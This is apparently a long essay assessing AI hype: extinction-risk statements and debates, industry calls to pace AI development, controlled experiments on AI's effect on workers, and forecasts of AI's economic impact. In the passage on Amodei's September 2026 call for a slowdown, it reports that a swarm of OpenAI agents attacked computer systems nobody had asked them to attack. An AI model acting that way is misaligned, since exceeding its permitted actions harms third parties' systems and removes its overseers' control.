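Some former colleagues criticised Hinton. Google had pushed out Gebru and then Margaret Mitchell after a dispute over the stochastic parrots paper, and Mitchell thought Hinton should have used his departure to condemn their treatment. Meredith Whittaker, who had organised protests at Google and now ran the messaging service Signal, said he had not supported the people who took risks to speak up earlier. Hinton answered on CNN that their concerns were less serious than machines taking over. His silence in 2020 doesn't affect whether his forecast is right, but his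 answer confirmed their criticism of his priorities.

### One sentence, and a debate

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people signed it, including Hinton, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

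The statement contained no request for a pause, no date, no probability and no claim about existing models, so a chief executive could sign it and keep training larger models. A supporter in the forum thread *Statement on AI extinction* saw its brevity as a strength because such a simple claim could attract a broad coalition. The signatories mentioned in the thread include the philosopher David Chalmers and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna responded in Scientific American that summer, arguing that the real threat was wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care, not an imagined power to wipe out humanity.

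On 22 June four researchers debated whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out hall in Toronto, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023). Bengio and Max Tegmark, the physicist who led FLI, argued that it does, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell that it doesn't. Karl von Wendt summarised their positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) and openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark.

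| Speaker | Is superhuman AI possible in the foreseeable future? | Is AI an existential threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Yes | Yes, with a probability above 10% |
| Bengio | Yes, in 5 to 20 years | Yes, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind about how soon |
| LeCun | Yes, though important parts are missing | No, the risk is as small as that from an asteroid, because people will build AI to be docile |
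| Melanie Mitchell | No | No, AI will be less capable than people for a long time and has no will of its own |

LeCun agreed with his opponents that superhuman AI was possible, while his debate partner did not. People who voted for their side could therefore have thought either that AI was too weak to be dangerous or that it was strong but easy to control. These beliefs call for quite different policies.

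Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and 92% said they were open to changing their minds. Afterwards 64% supported it, which made LeCun and Melanie Mitchell the winners under the organiser's rules. The voting system had broken down, so people emailed their final votes, and von Wendt notes that nobody knows how many did. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but that is the net change, and many more people may have switched in opposite directions. The results are also weak evidence of public opinion, because the audience had bought tickets to a debate about existential risk.

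### Whether the warnings were advertising

When the pause letter appeared, Bender called some of its questions "unhinged" and said that such hype helped the people building AI to sell it. Others used the word "criti-hype", coined by the historian of technology Lee Vinsel for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and presents them as dangers. *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* applies it to the letter. Michael Serazio (2026), a media scholar at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends it. They imply that a technology able to end civilisation can also handle everyday tasks such as answering email, and they appeal to investors, who are paying record prices and want the most powerful technology in history.

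A sincere company and a cynical one might issue the same warning, so we can't judge a company's sincerity from the warning alone. Better evidence of hype would be an internal document in which executives planned to exaggerate a danger, or investors who said that a warning had persuaded them to buy. The critics' case would also be stronger if warnings came only from people with something to sell.

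Some signatories did have commercial interests. Altman and Hassabis ran companies whose value depended on people believing that AI would become very powerful. Musk's interest was different. He had left OpenAI on bad terms, his foundation gave FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, and he had registered a new AI company, X.AI, in the same month as the letter. Diomidis Spinellis objected in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that the pause would mainly stop OpenAI and give its competitors, some of which employed signatories, time to catch up. The suspicion that signatories wanted to hold back a rival is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the charge that the letter was advertising, because calling GPT-4 dangerously powerful promotes OpenAI at its competitors' expense.

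Bengio was a professor with no chatbot to sell, and Hinton had just left a company that had one. Academics can gain attention and grants from a warning, but these are worth much less than a share in OpenAI. If a commercial interest discredits a warning, it should also discredit reassurance. LeCun worked for Meta, which would have suffered from strict rules, but his arguments still deserved an answer, and so did Altman's.

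People who take the warnings seriously reply that telling customers a product might kill them is a strange way to advertise it. Serazio's own research fits this rather well, since he found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs in more than 70 television commercials for AI. He could answer that the commercials are meant for customers and the warnings for investors. But warnings can also backfire. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that lawmakers and White House officials had come to see AI's leaders as a political liability. Some of the fears are also older than the products. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, points to work he did on AI's risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed.

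Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that its staff earnestly believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio answers that a warning can be sincere and still work as marketing. That is true, but it makes the accusation of hype much less interesting, because we can't judge whether a warning is right from the motives of the people giving it.

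### The camps in 2026

Bender and Hanna expanded their case into a book, *The AI Con*, in 2025. The interview series Voices of VR summarises its view of AI as an automation technology designed to consolidate power. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender still calls the companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". That fairly described much of what companies said in 2023, but it is very hard to defend now that AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Her complaints about labour and the environment don't depend on that claim, and AI can do more of this damage if it is capable.

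Many of the people building the models have moved the other way. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Jan Leike, who had played down ChatGPT's novelty in 2023. FLI's 2025 statement goes further and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The statement has 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter.

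Amodei himself called for a slowdown in September 2026. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He admitted that the attack did minimal economic damage. It still matters to the argument about hype because in 2023 FLI could only ask what future systems might do.

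In November he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators working inside the laboratories. It would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The law would let the government block training or releases. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

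David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that suit itself. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many firms making small custom models cannot. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had already told the two companies in September that they could slow down without asking for anything in return. He preferred to rely on product liability to discipline them. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

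Some critics who want more regulation were also suspicious of Amodei's position. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. As the leader, Anthropic would benefit from a rule that kept every company in its current position.

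The capture charge is easier to test than the advertising charge because it depends on a law's terms. Rules covering only the few companies that train the largest models would exempt the small firms in Sacks's argument, although VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small downloadable models. Anthropic has done some of what Sacks suggested by delaying the start of training for its next model by six weeks. It can't make its competitors do the same, and eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had not passed a law requiring them to.

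## Experiments with workers who used chatbots

Many people who called chatbots overhyped in 2023 doubted that software that made up facts could save much work. Researchers tested this by giving a language model to some workers and not to others, then comparing the two groups' output. Four such studies became the standard evidence. They came closer than exam scores to the research on real work that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted.

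### Customer support

The largest of the four studies, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), used a model older than ChatGPT. It covers a large software company whose support workers, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions from small American businesses by chat. In late 2020 and early 2021 the company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested replies, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. The assistant's developers had trained it further on past customer chats, giving extra weight to those of the best workers.

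The company did not choose at random who got the assistant. But only two people trained the staff to use it, so members of the same team started at different times. The economists could therefore compare the change in each worker's output with the change among colleagues who did not have it yet:

y_it = α_i + δ_t + β·AI_it + γ·X_it + ε_it

y_it is the number of problems that worker i solves per hour in month t. α_i is that worker's usual level, δ_t is anything that affects everybody that month, X_it is the worker's time in the job, and ε_it is noise. AI_it is 1 if the worker has the assistant and 0 if not, so β measures its effect. The adjustments matter because workers who got the assistant had already been solving more problems than those who never did. The estimated gain was 24% without adjusting for differences between workers and in their experience, and 15% after adjusting for both.

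The 2023 version of the paper reported a 14% gain in problems solved per hour, and 34% for novices and low-skilled workers. The 2025 article by Brynjolfsson and colleagues covers 5,172 workers, of whom 1,636 had the assistant. It reports a gain of 15%, from about 2 problems an hour to 2.3. The least skilled fifth gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant gain and the quality of their work fell slightly. New workers with the assistant did as well after two months as those without it did after more than six.

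Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant passed on the habits of the best workers, who therefore had little to gain from it themselves. To check whether workers had learned anything, the researchers looked at times when the assistant crashed. During these crashes, workers who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than before they had it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. Crashes were rare, so this evidence is noisy, but it counts against the idea that workers were only copying its suggestions.

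### Writing and programming

*Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports a randomised online experiment with 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes from their own line of work, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for something. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

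The control group took 27 minutes on average, and the group with ChatGPT took 11 minutes less, a saving of about 40%. Their grades were also 18% higher. If the time per task falls by a share r, output per hour is multiplied by

1 / (1 − r)

so a 40% saving means about two-thirds more work per hour. The true effect of using ChatGPT was probably larger, because a fifth of the people offered it did not use it and some of the control group did.

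People who had done badly on the first task improved most. The correlation between a person's grades on the two tasks was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it. The grades became more equal largely because people were handing in ChatGPT's writing. A third of the people offered ChatGPT said they had submitted its first answer unchanged, and most of those who edited it spent very little time doing so. Their grades were no better than those of unedited ChatGPT output, which the researchers had also sent to the graders.

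Noy and Zhang acknowledged that their tasks called for clear, fairly generic prose, which ChatGPT was best at, and did not require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. In the follow-up survey, about a third of the people who were not using ChatGPT at work said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked such knowledge. But 42% of those who had been offered it in the experiment were using it at work two months later, compared with 27% of the control group.

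The most quoted figure for programming, a 55.8% reduction in completion time, came from Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. In May and June 2022 they recruited 95 freelance programmers and asked them to write a small web server in JavaScript as fast as possible. About half had GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the control group took 161. By the formula above, the Copilot group did more than twice as much work per hour.

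The 95% confidence interval for the time Copilot saved runs from 21% to 89%. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. The programmers wrote a toy server that did not have to handle network requests, and they could see the 12 tests that their code had to pass. Their pay depended on speed, and nobody measured the quality of the code beyond those tests. Copilot's training data probably included many similar servers. The experiment is good evidence that Copilot could speed up a routine exercise, but it provides very little evidence about its effect on a large program that people have to maintain for years.

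### Consultants and the jagged frontier

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) ran the only one of the four experiments in which researchers set out to find a task where AI would hurt performance. They worked with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of the company's consultants who did not manage others. Some of the researchers were BCG employees, and the firm sells advice on AI, but it would have had little reason to want the finding that AI hurt performance on one task.

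Each consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing good prompts. About half the consultants got a task that the researchers expected GPT-4 to do well, and the rest got one they expected it to get wrong.

The first task was to develop a new shoe for a neglected market. It had 18 parts, including thinking up ideas, describing a prototype, dividing customers into groups and writing a persuasive memo. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the parts on average, worked 25.1% faster and got grades more than 40% higher. Dell'Acqua and colleagues put the gain in quality at 32% in the journal version, which came out in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026), but people still quote the 40%.

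The below-average consultants improved on their own baseline scores by 43%, and the above-average ones by 17%. Some of this gap would have appeared without any AI, because very low and very high scores are partly due to luck, and people who get them tend to score closer to the average on the next test.

For the second task, consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's three brands had the most potential to grow. They had notes from interviews with the company's staff and a spreadsheet of sales figures. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed what the figures meant. A careful reader could find the right answer by using both, but GPT-4 tended to miss the connection and recommend the wrong brand.

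About 84% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those with GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting. On average, access to the model made people 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The introduction was supposed to help but seems to have made things worse, perhaps because it encouraged people to rely on the model. Graders thought the recommendations written with AI were better argued, even when they were wrong, so a manager who judged the reports by how convincing they were would have had trouble noticing the problem.

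Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier". Tasks that seem equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides of it, so workers can't rely on difficulty to decide what to delegate. GPT-4 could pass the bar exam, for example, but then retract a correct list of six-letter words. A consultant can't easily predict that the model will manage a marketing plan but fail at a task that combines a spreadsheet with interviews.

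The researchers also described two ways of working that seemed to succeed. People they called "centaurs" did some parts of the work themselves and gave others to the model, while "cyborgs" went back and forth with it on every part. The researchers didn't assign consultants to either approach, so these approaches may have seemed successful because good consultants preferred them.

An employer should worry more about the second task if such tasks are common and mistakes on them do a lot of harm. Suppose a consultant has ten two-hour tasks, and nine of them suit the model. Saving a quarter of the time on those nine frees 4.5 hours. On the tenth, using the model raises the chance of a wrong answer by 19 percentage points. Leaving aside the improvement in quality, using AI for everything is worthwhile if a wrong answer does less harm than losing about 24 hours of work (4.5 / 0.19). A bad slogan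 does much less harm than that, but advising a client to invest in the wrong brand could do far more.

The real proportions can't be estimated from the experiment because its tasks weren't a random sample of a consultant's work over a year. The 18 parts belonged to one project, and the researchers chose the other task because the model would fail at it.

### Why both sides liked the results

Enthusiasts could point out that these were large effects for a first attempt. New office technology rarely makes people 40% faster within an hour of signing up for it, and three of the four studies had used models older than GPT-4. Doubters noted that the largest gains came from short, self-contained tasks chosen for an experiment. In Noy and Zhang's study and the programming study, language models were also unusually good at these tasks.

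Even a correct figure for a task can be a poor guide to a job. If AI-assisted tasks take up a share s of someone's working time, and AI cuts the time they need by a share r, the saving on the whole job is

s × r

A manager who spends a quarter of the week writing and does it in 40% less time saves 10% of the week. The saving will be smaller if checking takes time, and the employer will gain nothing if the finished memo then waits three days for approval. But people may also start doing useful work they never had time for, which an experiment with fixed tasks can't measure. Economists face the same problem when they turn task savings into national forecasts.

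This objection applies much less to the customer-support study, because it measured people's ordinary work over months. It also found the smallest of the headline gains, at 15%. That is worth a lot of money to a company with thousands of support workers, but it is hardly revolutionary. The work suited the technology, since many customers have similar problems and the company had kept records of how its best workers solved them.

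People also disagreed about what it meant that weaker workers gained most. An optimist could say that AI was spreading expertise and helping novices catch up, and a pessimist that it made mediocre work cheaper and did little for experts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues pointed out that a company whose novices had become more productive might hire more of them, or might replace support workers altogether. None of the four experiments measured wages, but Whitney Zhang told MIT News that the right policy could be very different if AI raised the wages of people who already earned a lot.

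Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of more than 100 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. This is consistent with the productivity results, because a worker with AI can beat a worker without it and still do worse than the AI. Noy and Zhang's participants came close to this when their editing didn't improve ChatGPT's drafts. The finding mainly challenges the assumption that adding a human reviewer will always improve the output.

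On this evidence, critics who said that chatbots were no use at work were wrong, but anyone who took 40% or 56% as the likely gain across a whole office was also guessing. In *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025), an overview of the experiments, the OECD says that the gains depend on how well the tool fits the task and on the user's expertise and ability to evaluate the output, as the BCG experiment would suggest.

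### Alibaba's best support workers

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in customer support at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. For four weeks in January and February 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 support workers an assistant and withheld it from another 3,045. The assistant used Alibaba's Qwen models to suggest what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. The paper dates from July 2026, but the model it tested was more than two years old by then.

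The average effects were small. Workers with the assistant identified problems 8.2% faster, but whole chats were only 1.1% shorter, a difference of less than six seconds. Ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. Customers were just as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues think this is because the assistant improved the conversation but gave workers no new power to grant refunds or exchanges.

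Workers used the suggestions in well under a third of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant in every chat would have roughly four times the effect, at least for the kind of worker who used it when it was available. That would still shorten chats by only about 4%.

The averages concealed very different results for the workers whom customers had rated lowest and highest before the experiment:

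| Effect of access to the assistant | Lowest-rated fifth | Highest-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | 5.9% shorter | No significant change |
| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Up 0.81 | Down 0.28 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | Down 21.5 percentage points | Up 7 percentage points |
| Customers returning within three days | No significant change | Up 0.9 percentage points |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had seen a small fall in quality among the best workers, and here the fall was larger. The highest-rated workers used the assistant least, in 18% of chats compared with 39% for the lowest-rated, and were more sceptical about it in a survey. The obvious explanation, that good workers trusted bad advice, therefore seems less likely.

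Ni and colleagues suspect that the AI assistant interrupted the way Alibaba's best support workers worked. Support workers there handle two or three chats at once. When the best ones used the assistant, they spent longer away from each conversation, often starting on another customer's problem, and took 8.6% longer to reply. More customers then contacted support again within ten minutes. The evidence for the extra time away is statistically weak, and nobody randomised how workers divided their attention, so this explanation is only a reasonable guess.

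Highly rated workers would tend to do worse later even without an assistant, for the same reason that low scorers tend to improve. The result therefore depends on comparing them with equally well-rated workers who had no assistant, which Ni and colleagues say their random assignment allows. All the workers in the experiment had been in the job for less than a year, so "best" means the best of the newcomers, and the result may not hold for more experienced workers.

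### Developers who felt faster than they were

Later programming studies mostly found smaller gains than the first one. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) describes a trial at Google in which 96 engineers did a more complex task. Those with AI were about 21% faster, though the range of uncertainty was wide. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports that a large field experiment at three organisations found a gain roughly half the original 55%. Again, less experienced developers gained most.

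METR, the nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, then found a drop in productivity. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier experiments had used artificial tasks or measures such as lines of code, which AI can increase without getting more done. They recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their own open-source projects for an average of five years. One of them, Domenic, worked on jsdom, which tries to reproduce most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript.

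The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They were free not to use AI if they thought it wouldn't help. The effect on completion time is

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

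and S came out at +19%. A task that would have taken two hours took about two hours and 23 minutes. Almost nobody had seen this coming:

| Who estimated the effect of AI | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists, before seeing the results | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, before seeing the results | −38% |
| The developers, before starting | −24% |
| The developers, after finishing | −20% |
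| Measured result | +19% |

The developers had done the work themselves, with and without AI, and were still wrong afterward about whether AI had helped. People do not always overestimate the benefit. The programmers who used Copilot in 2022 guessed that it had made them 35% more productive, which was an underestimate. But asking staff is an unreliable way for a company to measure the benefits of AI.

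Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it when it didn't help. They already knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complicated. The AI was often unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than half of its suggestions. It also lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The people who found ChatGPT useless in their jobs in 2023 had a similar complaint.

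The sample of 16 developers was small, and the confidence interval ranged from a 2% to a 39% slowdown. Fewer than half the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not apply to all programmers or to future models. The result was still strong evidence against assuming that a tool helps experts because it helps novices, and even stronger evidence against trusting people's impressions of their own speed.

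METR repeated the trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* gives the estimates from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Others took part but held back tasks they did not want to do without it. If those were the people and tasks that AI helped most, the experiment would underestimate the benefit. Agents also make time harder to measure, because a developer can run several at once. If three tasks run side by side for three hours, each takes three hours by the clock, although the developer has averaged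 one an hour.

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026). A larger speedup is easy to believe, since agents improved greatly over that period.

Some doubters remain unconvinced, including The Next Web, which argues that code that ships faster may bring more bugs later and that "the dependency has outpaced the evidence." A developer who turns down paid work rather than give up AI must value it highly. That could be because it saves time or because it makes the work more pleasant, and the 2025 trial gives good reason not to rely on developers' own judgment about which it is.

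## Estimates of the effect on jobs and growth

Economists who called AI overhyped in 2023 usually meant that it would add little to national output, or would do so slowly. Workplace trials of chatbots couldn't settle whether they were right, because nobody knew how much of the economy consists of tasks like those tested. Forecasters therefore estimated which tasks a language model could speed up, how much of each job those tasks made up, and how the savings would affect the national economy. Their estimates ranged from almost no effect to growth ten times as fast as today's.

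### Scoring tasks for exposure

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) supplied the scores that many later forecasts relied on. The title means that generative pre-trained transformers (the models behind ChatGPT) are general-purpose technologies, which spread through most industries and prompt further inventions in them, as electricity did. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

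"GPTs are GPTs" used O*NET, a US government database that lists 19,265 tasks in about 1,000 occupations. It counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, without any loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. Some tasks are exposed directly, because ChatGPT alone would be enough. Others would need additional software built on top of a model, which may not exist yet.

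If an occupation has N tasks, of which D are exposed directly and S only with software, its three exposure scores are

α = D / N

β = (D + S/2) / N

ζ = (D + S) / N

If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, two exposed directly and four exposed only with software, its α is 2/10, or 20%. Its β is (2 + 2)/10, or 40%, because tasks that need software count half, to allow for the extra investment. Its ζ is 6/10, or 60%.

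| Measure | Example occupation | Average share of tasks exposed | US workers with about half or more of their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| α (model alone) | 20% | 14–15% | 3% |
| β (software counts half) | 40% | 31–35% | 19% |
| ζ (software counts fully) | 60% | 47–56% | up to 49% |

The two most quoted findings use β. About 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The 10% threshold is low. An occupation scores exactly 10% if two tasks in ten might go faster with software that has not been written. Even if the software existed and halved the time for both tasks, the worker would save about a tenth of the week.

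Better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed. In jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree, about a third of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed. In jobs that need little or no preparation, such as washing dishes, none did.

The scores came from people and from GPT-4. The researchers labelled the obviously physical activities themselves, and contractors who had judged model outputs for OpenAI labelled the rest. An early version of GPT-4 applied much the same rules to every task. The averages were close, but the two often disagreed about which tasks were exposed. They agreed on direct exposure 81% of the time, although two raters who each marked a random 15% of the tasks as exposed would agree about 75% of the time. People and GPT-4 agreed much better on the average for an occupation, where errors on individual tasks partly cancel out.

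The human raters mostly didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. For example, the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" applies to both a casino cashier, who handles cash in person, and an online merchant, who sends an email. GPT-4 rated mathematicians as fully exposed without extra software, although it did worse than most entrants in a high-school maths contest at the time.

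The 80% figure is useful for deciding where to look for effects, but it isn't a forecast of them. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when firms would use the models, and their measure of exposure doesn't distinguish a tool that helps a worker from one that replaces them. They called the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary, guessed that real savings would be smaller, and acknowledged that their raters came from too few occupations to judge the rest well. They also wrote that the exposure analysis "would largely be invalidated" if people's jobs can't really be divided into lists of tasks.

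### How Goldman Sachs reached 300 million jobs

Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, published the best-known forecast on 26 March 2023. Its economists Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues used the same database but scored it differently:

1. Of O*NET's 39 kinds of work activity, they judged that AI could take over parts of 13, such as analysing data and scheduling work.
2. O*NET rates the difficulty of these activities from 1 to 7, and they assumed that AI could manage up to 4. Working out the interest cost of financing a new building is a 4, and analysing the cost of medical care at every US hospital is a 6.
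3. They left out occupations that people do mainly outdoors or by physical labour. For the others, they weighted the tasks by importance and complexity to find the share of the work that AI could do.
4. Weighting the occupations by employment gave 25% of all work in the United States. The share was 46% in office support, 44% in law and 6% in construction.
5. They extended this to other countries, assuming no effect on farming in poorer ones. The result was 18% of the world's work, which they put at the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs.

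The 300 million figure is the amount of work AI could do, expressed as full-time jobs, not a forecast of layoffs. A quarter of the work in each of four jobs, for example, counts as one job. Hatzius and colleagues thought AI would help most of the workers affected. For illustration, they assumed that AI would replace people in jobs where it could do at least half of the work, which made up 7% of US employment. It would assist another 63% of workers and have little effect on the remaining 30%.

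To estimate the effect on economic growth, they took the likely productivity gain for assisted workers from studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI. Most of these studies found that output per worker grew two to three percentage points a year faster after adoption. They also assumed that most of the displaced 7% would find new jobs in which they were only slightly less productive. Together, these assumptions added about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years. That would have more than doubled the average growth rate of 1.3% a year in the decade to 2022, according to Bloomberg News' *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth*.

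Hatzius and colleagues estimated the gain at 1.4 percentage points a year for the countries that Goldman Sachs follows, and concluded from this that AI could eventually raise world output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion. They don't show how they got the 7% figure, and an extra 1.4 points a year for ten years compounds to about 15%. They expected poorer countries to benefit later, which may explain some of the difference.

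Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani were less confident than the headlines suggested. In their March 2023 report, they estimated that AI could raise annual US productivity growth by 0.3 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on the difficulty of the tasks it could do, how many people it displaced and how fast firms adopted it. They thought this too uncertain to include in the bank's economic forecasts.

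The ten years in Goldman Sachs' forecast start when about half of businesses have adopted the technology, not in 2023. Reaching that level took roughly 20 years for both the electric motor and the personal computer. If AI spread at the same speed, the boom would begin in the 2040s, even later than Krugman's "economic story for the 2030s". Goldman Sachs and Krugman were therefore much closer on timing than their headlines suggested. The bank's later *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* forecasts a measurable effect from that year and an addition of 0.4 percentage points to annual US growth by 2034.

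### Acemoglu's multiplication

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared a Nobel prize in 2024, used similar inputs and got a far smaller estimate in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 working paper that a journal published the following year. He had already warned in *Power and Progress*, a 2023 book written with Simon Johnson, that companies often automate work without making it much more productive.

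The paper estimates total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output not explained by the quantities of labour and capital used. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, then

gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu filled in the terms as follows:

1. Tasks that language models and related AI could affect make up 19.9% of the economy, according to exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues.
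2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the economy.
3. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of an affected task. This is the average of the 40% saving in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and the 14% gain in the first version of the customer-support study.
4. Labour is a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the saving on their total cost is 14.4%.

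Multiplying these gives

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66% over ten years. That is less than 0.07% a year, too little for anyone to notice. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Allowing for harder ones brought the figure down to 0.53%.

| | Goldman Sachs | Acemoglu |
|---|---|---|
| What the forecast measures | Output per hour or worker | TFP |
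| Share of US work exposed | 25% | 19.9% |
| Share of exposed work that firms will use AI for | No separate reduction | 23% |
| Source for the size of the gain | Studies of firms using older AI | Two experiments with language models |
| When the ten years start | When half of businesses have adopted AI | Now |
| Total effect after ten years | About 16% | 0.66% |

Part of the gap arises because output per worker and total factor productivity (TFP) are different measures. When productivity rises, firms invest more, so output per worker grows more than TFP. But Acemoglu estimates that even with this extra investment, national output would rise by only around 1%.

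The two forecasts differ little on how much work is exposed to AI, and far more on how much of that work firms will use it for. If firms used AI for all the work that Acemoglu counts as exposed, his estimate would rise from 0.66% to 2.9%. Using Goldman's exposure figure of 25% as well would raise it to 3.6%.

Most of the remaining difference comes from the size of the productivity gain. Goldman applies the gain to all of a worker's output, while Acemoglu applies it only to the tasks that AI can do. A worker whose output grows by an extra 2.6 percentage points a year, the median in Goldman's studies, produces about 29% more after ten years. Saving 27% of the time on a quarter of a job raises output by about 7%.

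Neither choice is very well supported. Goldman's studies covered firms that had chosen to adopt AI and may have been growing faster anyway. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of when businesses would profit from using computer vision to replace people who inspect things by eye. The share is probably higher for language models, because anyone can subscribe to a chatbot, while a vision system may have to be built for a particular workplace. His 27% is also oddly low for these tasks, since Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed only if a model could save at least half the time. Using 50% instead would almost double his result, to about 1.2%, which is still modest.

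A more basic objection is that Acemoglu left out some kinds of gain. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* asks why his estimate is so much lower than other economists', and begins with the four ways AI can raise productivity in his own model: automating more tasks, making people better at the tasks they keep, improving at tasks that machines already do, and creating new kinds of work. His headline figure counts only the first two. If AI speeds up medical research, for example, most of the benefit will come from treatments that don't exist yet, which no list of today's tasks includes. Acemoglu thought such breakthroughs unlikely to matter much within ten years. Although a proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds almost nothing to GDP, AI's mathematical results in 2026 make his assumption less safe.

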